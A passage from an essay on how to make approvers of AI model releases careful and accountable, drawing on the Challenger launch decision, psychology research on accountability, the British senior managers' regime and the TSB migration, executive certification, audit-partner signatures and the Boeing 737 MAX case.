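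We shouldn't take this as a general case against adding people. Bunn replied to Sagan in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, suggesting further ways a larger guard force could backfire, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. He cited some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that such effects had occurred at American nuclear plants. But he noted, as Sagan had acknowledged, that none of these arguments show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. They show only that managers should think carefully about how many guards they need.

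### Where the Challenger engineers' objection stopped

On 28 January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather. A seal in one of its booster rockets failed, and all seven people on board died. The launch had gone through a long series of reviews, and engineers had objected the night before. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident shows how their objection did not reach the officials who made the final decision to launch.

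NASA's readiness reviews had four levels. At Level IV, the lowest, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. Project managers reviewed the certificates at Level III, and the manager of the whole shuttle programme reviewed the results at Level II. A NASA associate administrator chaired the final review at Level I.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints between the booster segments. In the cold, the rubber hardens and seals more slowly. The engineer Roger Boisjoly compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch.

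In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA at Level III, disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol's staff then asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes.

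Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they concluded that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, one of them read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at NASA, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

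| Level | Who | What happened to the objection |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Morton Thiokol | Engineers objected; managers overruled them |
| III | Mulloy and Reinartz, NASA project managers | They heard the objection and considered it resolved |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, shuttle programme manager | Nobody told him |
| I | Jesse Moore, associate administrator | Nobody told him |

The objection stopped at Level III. Early in the evening, Reinartz's deputy had suggested alerting Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to. Around 11:30pm, he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about bad weather where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but didn't mention the argument they had just had about the seals. At 5am, Mulloy told William Lucas, who ran NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, only that Thiokol had raised a concern and then settled it. Lucas was not in the line of approval for the launch and did not pass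 the matter on.

Mulloy had a reason for this. Project managers solved many problems without reporting them to Level II, and he believed that the launch broke no formal limit and needed no waiver. An organisation can't function if its managers pass every disagreement upwards. But when a manager reports only the disagreements he considers unresolved, the people above him have to rely on his judgement even in cases where they might want to question it.

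Earlier warnings had stopped at the same place. After a main seal failed on a flight in 1985, NASA placed a constraint on later launches, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy's project didn't classify the erosion of the seals as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have alerted Aldrich. The engineer in our fictional company did much the same thing by logging the February incident as minor.

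All three of our calculations help explain what happened, though none fits exactly. Moore and Aldrich shared a blind spot because they both depended on paperwork that didn't mention the seals. Nobody answered Reinartz's final question, but the engineers had already spoken up at some personal sacrifice and had good reason to think another attempt would fail. Hardy and the others also relied on one another's approval. Hardy deferred to Thiokol, whose managers were reconsidering partly because of his reaction, and a document signed by one of those managers reassured Lucas.

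The calculations leave out a change in the burden of proof, which may have been more important. Thiokol's engineers usually had to show that the rocket was ready to fly. Lund testified that they found themselves trying to prove that night that it would not work, and that they couldn't. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

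The commission also thought it "highly unlikely" that the people in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts. Lucas and the launch director both testified that they would have objected or waited, but they said this after seven people had died, when it would have been hard to say anything else.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (first published in 1996), the sociologist Vaughan (2015) gives a reason to doubt that more information would have been enough. She describes a "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually accept departures from their own safety rules. Engineers repeatedly tried to fix the seals, the shuttle kept returning from its flights, and NASA began to treat the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan saying that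 behaviour that looks deviant to outsiders "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

If Vaughan is right, a fifth level of review might not have helped, because new reviewers could have learned to accept the damage too. The managers at Level III knew about the damage and believed there was plenty of margin. Approvers at an AI developer could also gradually come to accept more risk if they judge each model against its predecessor, as OpenAI's may have done with Astra. Each release without a visible disaster would make the next one seem safer than it is.

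### What makes a second approval worth having

A second approver is most useful if she can find something the first could not. She needs her own tests, or at least access to the raw results, and she should record her opinion before she hears anyone else's. The approvers can then discuss what they found, since the calculations on voting suggest that six people who share what they know do far better than six who vote without conferring.

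An approver also needs to know what she is supposed to check. When a nurse asks a colleague about a doubtful dose, the colleague has a clearer task than if she had to countersign everything. An approver responsible for one danger, such as the model helping someone make biological weapons, is less likely to assume that somebody else has looked into it.

Her objection has to reach the person who decides, preferably in her own words. At NASA, managers who thought the matter was closed passed up a summary instead. A chief executive who hears that staff "raised and resolved" a concern can't tell whether better evidence changed their minds or they gave up.

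The burden of proof also matters. An approver who must show that a model is dangerous will often fail, because there is so little evidence about rare disasters. If the team that wants to launch must instead show that the model is safe enough, the lack of evidence becomes a reason to wait. This will delay some harmless models, and a company may reasonably decide that the delay isn't worth it for a minor update.

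## Does having to justify a decision improve it?

A team that must show its model is safe enough has to explain its reasoning to somebody. People who expect to explain a decision seem likely to think harder about it. Psychologists have tested this idea for decades under the name accountability, which *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) defines as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others.

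A review of the experiments found that expecting to justify a decision improves thinking only under certain conditions. The person must not know what the audience thinks, because then she has to prepare for objections from several directions and can't simply agree with it. The audience must be well informed, or she could get away with a weak argument, and she must accept that it has a right to ask for her reasons. She must also know before she decides that she will have to explain how she reached her decision.

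Experimenters often create these conditions on purpose. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual arrangement, in which researchers tell volunteers only that someone will judge the quality of their reasons and reveal as little as possible about that person's preferences. Most employees, by contrast, know their boss's views very well.

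### When people know what the audience wants

Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarizes Tetlock's 1985 argument that people generally want the approval and respect of the people they answer to. If so, people who know their audience's opinion can win its approval most easily by adopting that opinion. They may do this without being dishonest, for example by giving more weight to evidence their audience would like.

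*Do the Right Thing* tested this with staff from several advertising agencies, who took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Being accountable could lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the group they felt they answered to. Members of a release committee answer to different people, so a security engineer and a head of sales may both prepare conscientiously for the same meeting and still interpret one test result in opposite ways.

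People who learn that they must explain a decision only after making it tend to look for reasons why they were right. Suppose our fictional safeguards lead approves the filters in February, and in April a customer finds a way around them. If the company asks her to justify the approval, she has an incentive to call the method exotic. In January, when she had nothing to defend, she would have considered it with a more open mind. Chang and colleagues cite related research in which people who had to answer for results became more committed to projects they had already spent money on.

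Hall (2015) lists other bad effects that researchers have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. So a company could do harm by requiring people to explain their decisions.

### Judging the method or the result

Process accountability means being judged on how a decision was made, and outcome accountability means being judged on how it turned out. For a long time most researchers preferred the first. People who answer for results may become anxious, and they aren't told how to do better. In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two by asking people to judge the attitudes of others. They likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. Chang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that answering for outcomes reduces complex thinking, but the 1996 paper left out the averages and spreads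 that later researchers needed to calculate the size of the effect.

The advantage of process accountability seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made predictions from several clues. People judged on their process did consistently better than people judged on their results in simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. The researchers argue that process accountability helps people work out rules about individual clues, which are little use when the clues interact.

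A release decision looks more like the complex task. Skill in biology and weak filters may each be tolerable in a model without the other, but an approver who scores them separately and adds up the scores could miss the danger of having both.

A summary of de Langhe (2011), in *Contingencies*, goes further, concluding that judging managers by their results is justified because most business problems are complex. This doesn't quite follow. If the two methods do equally well, a company could choose either, and other considerations, such as fairness to people who had bad luck, might decide which. Another paper found no effect, as its title states: *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

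*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. Performance was 0.48 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability in the six complex tasks, and 0.96 higher under process accountability in the three simple ones. Difficulty explains only part of the disagreement between experiments, because I² (the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain) was still 92% among the complex tasks and 84% among the simple ones. The paper's table also appears to contain at least one copying error, since it lists identical numbers of participants for two different experiments. The exact figures are therefore less trustworthy than the general pattern, which agrees with de Langhe and colleagues.

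### Ten months of forecasting

The largest of these experiments is also the closest to an approver's work, because it asked people to judge uncertain events. Chang and colleagues studied 1,850 volunteers in a forecasting tournament from August 2014 to June 2015. They gave probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could update their estimates until the answer was known.

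All the forecasters had the same 90 minutes of training in forecasting. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on process, or on both equally. Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful each person's written reasons were.

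The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors, Σ(*f* − *o*)². *f* is the probability given to each possible answer, and *o* is 1 for the answer that turned out to be right and 0 for the rest. If there are two possible answers, someone who gives 75% to the right one scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often a written reason changed a reader's forecast |
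|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

On a question with two answers, a forecaster would get these scores by always giving the right answer a probability of about 63%, 61% and 59%, respectively. The gap between accuracy and process was small (0.23 standard deviations), but it grew during the tournament. Among individuals, rather than group averages, it was even smaller, and on a second measure of accuracy it was not significant.

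A separate group that answered to nobody did worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 for a group judged on accuracy. That suggests some kind of accountability helped considerably. However, Chang and colleagues warn that the people in the two groups were not well matched. The unaccountable group had also received no training, although training made no significant difference to forecasters judged on accuracy.

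People judged on process were better at persuading others, and when readers changed their forecasts, the new forecasts were more accurate 85% of the time. This helps in a company where one person tests the model and another approves it, because colleagues learn more from the person who writes the clearer report, even though she may be a slightly worse judge.

The forecasters who were judged on accuracy got a new score about three times a month, so they could find out what worked. Approvers lack this advantage, and a company learns much less about them from releases that cause no visible harm. Suppose a careful approver passes models that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, while a careless one passes models with a 2% chance. If a company's approver is equally likely to be either kind, ten releases without a disaster raise the odds that the approver is careful only from even to (0.99/0.98)<sup>10</sup>,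 or about 1.11 to 1. Starting from the same even odds, a single release that ended in disaster would still leave one chance in three that the approver was careful. A company that judged approvers only on outcomes would therefore mostly be rewarding luck.

It could still score the parts of the job where results come quickly. For instance, the head of evaluations might predict how long outside testers will need to get past the filters, and find out within weeks. The handbook chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* observes that people can be held accountable for both process and outcome.

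### The option that is easiest to defend

People who expect to be blamed may not choose the option they think is best. In *C. Y. A.* ("cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) call a decision defensive when a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but deliberately picks another to protect themselves. By this definition, an approver who releases a model because she wrongly thinks it is safe is mistaken but not defensive.

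In a survey, 950 managers in a large German public administration reported how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

In 35% of the managers' own examples, the motive was to avoid conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and in 19% it was pressure from superiors. One manager was fairly confident that an outside applicant would do a job better but hired the internal candidate whom superiors wanted. Few mentioned legal consequences. Managers made fewer defensive decisions in teams that looked for the causes of a failure rather than someone to blame, although the survey can't show which came first. A later experiment by Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, supports a causal link.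 When 315 managers were given a hypothetical situation, they decided more defensively if people in it felt unsafe speaking up and the leader also seemed inauthentic.

The survey relied on managers to report their own failings and to pass the invitation on to their subordinates, which some may have been reluctant to do. Artinger and colleagues therefore think their figures are too low. We should still be cautious about applying them to AI developers, since German civil servants face very different pressures from executives with a model to launch.

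Those pressures determine whether a defensive approver tends to approve or refuse. Let *p* be the chance that a release causes serious harm, *D* her personal loss if it does, and *L* her personal loss if she holds the model back. If she thinks only of protecting herself, she approves when *pD* < *L*, that is, when *p* is below *L*/*D*. The benefit to customers and the harm to the public don't appear in this calculation.

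Suppose an approver would lose 100 points after a disaster, because everyone would remember her signature, and only 1 point for a delay. She would then approve only if the risk of disaster were below 1%. She might ask for another month of tests that she doesn't expect to learn from, much as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary scans. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis describe a similar worry that public officials may do nothing useful because they fear a personal loss.

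Now suppose two rivals have released similar models. If hers causes harm, she can point out that the whole industry judged such models acceptable, so she might lose 20 points for a disaster. Delay has become embarrassing, and she loses 4 points for it. She will now approve any model with a risk below 20%. That includes a model with a 5% risk, which she would have stopped in the first case, although nothing about the model has changed.

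Artinger and colleagues give an example of this kind of recklessness. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some investors bought assets they thought were overvalued because everyone else was buying them. An approver may have an honest reason to consider rivals, since a model adds less danger if criminals can already use a similar one. To tell this reason from the defensive one, a colleague could ask her how much danger the model adds and see whether she has tried to estimate it.

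Artinger and colleagues recommend rewarding managers for good process, because they can't control results. But Chang and colleagues note that people judged on clear guidelines tend to fall back on standard practice, since they can then claim to have done everything expected of them. An approver who has completed every required test has a good defence even if she suspects that the tests missed the real danger.

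### Does signing your name make you more careful?

A company might hope to get some of the benefits of accountability just by asking each approver to sign. For several years, the evidence that a signature could change behaviour seemed excellent. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) claimed that people were more honest if they signed a statement at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom.

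In one laboratory study, 101 people solved number puzzles for money and reported their own scores on a form. The share who exaggerated was 79% among those who signed at the bottom and 37% among those who signed at the top. The paper also described a field experiment with 13,488 forms from a car insurer, in which customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom. Governments around the world spent time and effort trying to move signatures to the top of their forms.

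*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) later reported six studies with 5,794 people, none of which found the effect. The last study repeated the original puzzle experiment with 1,235 people. All five people who wrote the 2012 paper took part in this work. They also reported that the two groups of customers in the insurance data had differed by about 15,000 miles before signing, which suggested that the random assignment had failed.

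In 2021, Data Colada's *Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty* argued that the insurance data were fraudulent. One of the original authors, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, was "completely convinced" and, with two co-authors, had asked the journal to retract the paper. The journal published its *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* on 13 September 2021. Two years later, Data Colada's bloggers, Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, alleged in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023) that a different person had tampered with the puzzle study. They had found rows out of order in the spreadsheet, and hidden records in the file suggested that someone had moved several of them from one group to another by hand.

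A person's name on a document is poor evidence that that person checked its contents. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #100*, a web page where authors record who handled the data, three of the paper's five authors state that the co-authors never had the raw data from the puzzle study.

The retraction withdraws the claim about where to sign. Kristal and colleagues say they don't have enough evidence to tell whether signing is better than not signing. Two studies found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing at all, but Kristal and colleagues also mention an unpublished experiment in which people who signed first cheated less than people who saw no honesty statement. They leave open whether oaths and honour codes work.

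Even a reliable effect would not have told us much about approvers. These studies measured whether people lied for small sums when they knew the truth. An approver who signs a release after skimming the report may sincerely believe the model is safe, and the studies give no evidence that signing would make her read more closely. It might if she expected someone to question her later, or if the signature carried a penalty, as it does in some regulated industries.

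### When the launch date is already public

Suppose our fictional chief executive tells a conference on 1 March that the new model will go on sale on the 15th. The head of risk receives the safeguards report on the 5th and has to explain to him whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

At least two of the four conditions that Lerner and Tetlock found helpful are missing, because she knows what he wants to hear and he isn't well informed. He will read two pages and is not a specialist, so a thin argument may satisfy him. A third condition is met, since his authority over her gives him the right to ask. The fourth is that she hasn't yet committed herself, which is true unless she approved the date before he announced it. If she did, finding a serious problem now would mean admitting that she had been too optimistic in February. Requiring her to write a longer justification would probably produce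 a longer argument for launching on the 15th.

The announced launch date also changes which decision is easiest to defend. Before the announcement, the approver's request for two more weeks would have passed as ordinary caution. Now it would publicly embarrass the chief executive, and everyone would know the approver had caused it. She can protect herself by approving the launch and listing her reservations in an appendix. Nobody will mention the appendix unless something goes wrong, and then she can use it to show that she warned him.

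None of this makes a bad decision certain. Chief executives do move release dates, as Altman did in July 2025 when OpenAI was a week away from publishing a model's weights. A head of risk may also care more about the danger than about her boss's approval, and most of the experiments involved students with no professional standards to uphold. But if the company wants to learn anything from her justification, it should ask for one before the chief executive names a date, and have her defend it to someone who understands the tests and whose opinion she can't guess.

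## What changed when other industries made named people answerable?

Regulators in banking and accounting have made companies name the person responsible for particular duties, and have sometimes punished that person. It is hard to measure whether this makes people more careful, because governments usually bring in such rules after a scandal, when companies are already behaving more cautiously and other rules are changing too. The most convincing evidence comes from cases where some people became personally answerable while others in similar jobs did not.

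### How Britain holds senior bankers responsible

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes the commission's warning that responsibility "too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned".

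Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most of the finance industry. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The firm combines these statements in a responsibilities map, which shows who manages what. The map must show who is responsible for certain duties, such as supervising outside suppliers. Regulators approve senior managers before they start work. The firm itself certifies each year that less senior staff who could still do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

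A senior manager must take reasonable steps to make sure her part of the business follows the rules. She doesn't break this duty just because something goes wrong. Under a separate provision, the Duty of Responsibility, regulators can act against her if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea in 2016, so regulators have to prove they had not.

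Regulators can fine managers or ban them from the industry. Employers can cut deferred bonuses or recover money they have already paid. The legal test concerns what a manager did to prevent a failure, so this is mostly process accountability, although a bad outcome usually prompts the investigation.

### TSB's failed migration

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a version of Sabadell's platform by the end of 2017, partly to save money. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, explains what went wrong.

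Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, was to build and run the new platform. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm before he joined TSB in October 2015. At TSB he managed the migration, supervised SABIS and owned the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank. So he was checking a company he had recently worked for, on a project he was trying to deliver. The regulator didn't criticise the appointment, but found that TSB had relied too heavily on SABIS because both belonged to the same group.

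TSB's approval process was thorough on paper. The head of each business area worked through a checklist, filed the evidence in a shared data room and signed a statement that the area was ready. Risk staff and internal auditors gave separate opinions, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports. The board received a 972-page memorandum recommending that the migration go ahead.

Abarca was instrumental in postponing the migration that TSB had planned for 5 November 2017. On 29 September, almost a month before its board approved a new plan, TSB announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018. The new plan contained 15 principles for limiting risk. By January, risk staff were warning that an April migration would mean departing from three of them. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that TSB and Abarca always intended to wait until the bank was ready.

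TSB also had warnings about SABIS. It had moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and each had run into problems. In October 2017, Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the defects behind these incidents, and that recovery had been too slow. TSB still didn't formally reassess whether SABIS could handle the rest of the migration.

On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident about the migration, although some tests were unfinished. SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers and considered four of them critical. It had asked those four to confirm their readiness only the day before, and three had replied. Almost all these assurances came with caveats about unfinished work. The fourth supplier replied on 10 April, the day the directors met to decide whether to give up TSB's right to a copy of the Lloyds system.

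Abarca didn't ask for an updated assurance. On 17 April he signed a statement that SABIS was prepared, and wrote of its confirmation, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." SABIS's letter was in the data room, but nobody included it in the board's papers. The directors relied on Abarca's paragraph, which left out the caveats, much as NASA's senior officials had relied on paperwork that didn't mention the seals.

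TSB migrated over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The customer data moved correctly, but online, telephone and branch banking failed, and returning to the Lloyds system was practically impossible. The regulator counted 1.9 million affected customers, and the problems lasted until December. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings* puts the compensation at £32.7 million. Its figure of 5.2 million affected customers was TSB's total number of customers.

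In December 2022 the two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca in April 2023, almost five years after the migration. It started with 15% of his annual income of £777,357, or £116,600, and reduced that by 30% because he agreed to settle. He paid £81,620, about 38 days' income. The regulator did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and saw no need to increase the fine to deter others.

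The regulator punished him for failing to supervise SABIS properly, a narrower fault than launching a bad system. He should have reassessed the supplier after the early problems and questioned its assurances before passing them on. Chief information officers at other banks can learn from this what to do differently, which would be much harder if the regulator had only blamed him for the outcome.

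The case gives less support to the idea that naming someone prevents failures. The regime was in force for almost the whole project and Abarca's duties were in writing, yet he accepted a letter he should have questioned. He might have been less careful without the regime, but we can't tell from one case.

### Ten years of the British regime

The Prudential Regulation Authority tried to assess the regime as a whole in 2020. It surveyed 140 firms, and about 120 replied. In the responses, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour for the better. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of some 1,500 institutions. A well-chosen sample of that size can still be informative. The bigger problem is that firms were telling their own regulator what they thought of its rules, and the regulator itself advised caution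 for this reason.

A separate survey by the Banking Standards Board asked bank employees whether their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees have less reason to flatter a regulator, but the survey had no comparison group outside the regime, and the mix of employees taking part changed between those years.

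Records of what firms did are less encouraging. Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the Prudential Regulation Authority received 16 such notices about senior managers, who held about 7,850 posts in total, or roughly one notice a year for every 2,200 posts. Either senior managers behaved very well or firms were reluctant to report them, and the regulator plans to remind firms of the rules. Firms also reported cutting bonuses over nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the regulator couldn't tell whether the regime had made such cuts more common.

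Few cases have ended in penalties. The Prudential Regulation Authority had opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and the 2020 evaluation. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, and the law firm expected more fines within two years. By May 2026, according to Mondaq's *The King’s Speech*, there had been no cases at all under the Duty of Responsibility and no noticeable rise in action against individuals. (The regulator brought Abarca's case under the conduct rules.)

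The regime could be working even with few fines. About 70% of the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisors said it helped them hold individuals to account. When they find a problem at a bank, they can ask which senior manager will fix it, and that manager knows they will ask again. But managers who see few penalties may stop worrying about them. The Authority found that managers had grown less nervous as they became familiar with the regime, perhaps because they had learned what was required of them or how rarely anyone was punished.

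The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out an aim, shared with the regulators, of halving the regime's burden on firms. The government concluded that several legal requirements did nothing to improve governance or conduct. Some firms told it that the annual certificates had become a formality, but a small minority argued that certification made staff below senior management feel responsible.

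In October 2026 the regulators proposed to abolish certification. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the regime covers about 139,000 people, and that the FCA expects annual compliance costs of £434.5 million to fall by around 53%. Firms would no longer need advance approval for some senior appointments, such as heads of internal audit, but would have to notify the regulators. The Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) explains that the regulators would still approve chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs. The duty to take reasonable steps would remain.

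These changes could weaken the regime. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) notes that the regulators want to reduce the burden even where they recognise that this may increase risk. The regulators would also remove the catch-all category of senior manager to which Abarca belonged, so firms would have to give those duties to somebody else. According to National Law Review, this change would apply only to firms regulated solely by the FCA, but A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) suggests it would also affect banks. If it does, a bank like TSB might have to move responsibility for technology to an executive who knows less about it.

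The regulators will still require written responsibilities for a few senior people but are dropping most of the paperwork about everyone else, based on a judgement about costs. Nobody has compared similar firms inside and outside the regime to see which part of it made people more careful.

### Bankers who could lose their own money

Nineteenth-century marriage law provides a better comparison. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. If a national bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Bank managers usually held shares, so a failure could cost them some of their personal wealth.

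How much a bank manager had at risk depended partly on when he had married. Under the older law, a husband generally took control of his wife's property, and his creditors could claim it. States then passed laws that protected the property of women who married afterwards. Two managers could therefore run similar banks at the same time with different amounts of family wealth at risk.

Banks took more risk when their managers had married under the new laws. These banks borrowed more relative to their capital, were more likely to keep renewing doubtful loans, and broke lending rules more often. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873.

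The effect was strongest among managers with wealthy wives, because those managers had the most to gain from the protection. Recently married managers may have been younger, and younger men may have been more willing to gamble, but age alone wouldn't explain this pattern. Koudijs and colleagues also found no evidence that the protection increased investment in the surrounding counties, so the extra risk doesn't seem to have brought local businesses any obvious benefit.

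This is the strongest evidence that personal exposure makes decision-makers more cautious, but it concerns money, not the duty to explain a decision. The bankers' exposure was also nearly automatic, because a creditor didn't have to show that a particular manager had been careless. A British regulator does have to show this, and it took almost five years to collect about five weeks' income from Abarca.

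### Executives who certify and auditors who sign

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their company's accounts personally. An executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Congress changed much else at the same time, including the rules for auditors and for companies' internal controls, so any improvement after 2002 could have had several causes. Some researchers instead studied an order that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, issued that summer. It gave more than 900 large companies until 14 August to have their executives certify recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant reaction in share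 prices. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied the 42 banking groups covered by the order and found that share prices rose for those that certified before the deadline.

Banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to check, so investors may have learned more from a banker's personal assurance than from a manufacturer's. Both studies measured what investors believed, though, so they don't show whether the executives had read the accounts more carefully.

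Executives may also avoid what they have to vouch for by reaching the same result another way. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Act, American companies relied less on accounting adjustments to improve their profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An executive at an AI developer who had to certify every frontier release could classify fewer products as frontier models.

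Audit partners are a closer parallel to approvers, because they review a team's work and decide whether it is good enough. British audit reports used to carry only the firm's name. For financial years ending from April 2009, the partner in charge had to sign in their own name. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies' accounts before and after the change, and with those of companies in other countries.

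Their results suggest that partners became stricter. Companies reported fewer unexplained accounting adjustments and were less likely to barely meet a profit target. Auditors issued more qualified opinions, in which they warn readers of a problem with the accounts. Audit fees also rose, perhaps because partners did more work or wanted payment for the added personal risk.

American audit firms had to start naming their partners in 2017. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the change in audits covered by the rule with the change in several comparison groups over the same period. It found little evidence that naming partners affected audit quality or price.

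Several things could explain the difference. British partners signed the report itself, while American firms named the partner on a separate form that few investors were likely to look up. The name may also have added little because the people who mattered already knew who was in charge. American partners probably had less room to improve too, since by 2017 a dedicated regulator had been inspecting their work for more than a decade and investors could sue their firms.

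The British result may also partly reflect the financial crisis, which gave auditors good reason to be stricter in 2009 whether or not they signed. Comparison companies abroad help only if the crisis affected their auditors in the same way. Carcello and Li may still be right about British partners, but the American study makes it risky to expect the same improvement elsewhere.

| Reform | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
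|---|---|---|---|
| British senior managers' regime | None; firms gave their own opinion | About 95% reported better behaviour | Firms were answering their regulator |
| Protection of bankers' family wealth, New England | Managers who married before and after the new laws | Less personal exposure, more risk | Small banks in the nineteenth century |
| Certification by US executives | Share prices around the certification deadline | Mixed | Measures investors' beliefs |
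| British audit partners' signatures | Before and after, with companies abroad | Stricter audits, higher fees | Overlapped with the financial crisis |
| Naming of US audit partners | Affected audits and several comparison groups | Little change | Covers only the early effects |

### Whom the blame reached at Boeing

A penalty can make a decision more careful only if it threatens someone who can change that decision. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, show that the person facing the penalty may have little power over the decision. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

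American prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the model. He had dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration officials who decided how much training pilots needed. In November 2016, he discovered during a simulator session that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than he had told them. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors said that he then hid what he had learned, and that as a result the pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS.

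Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had changed the software without telling him, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

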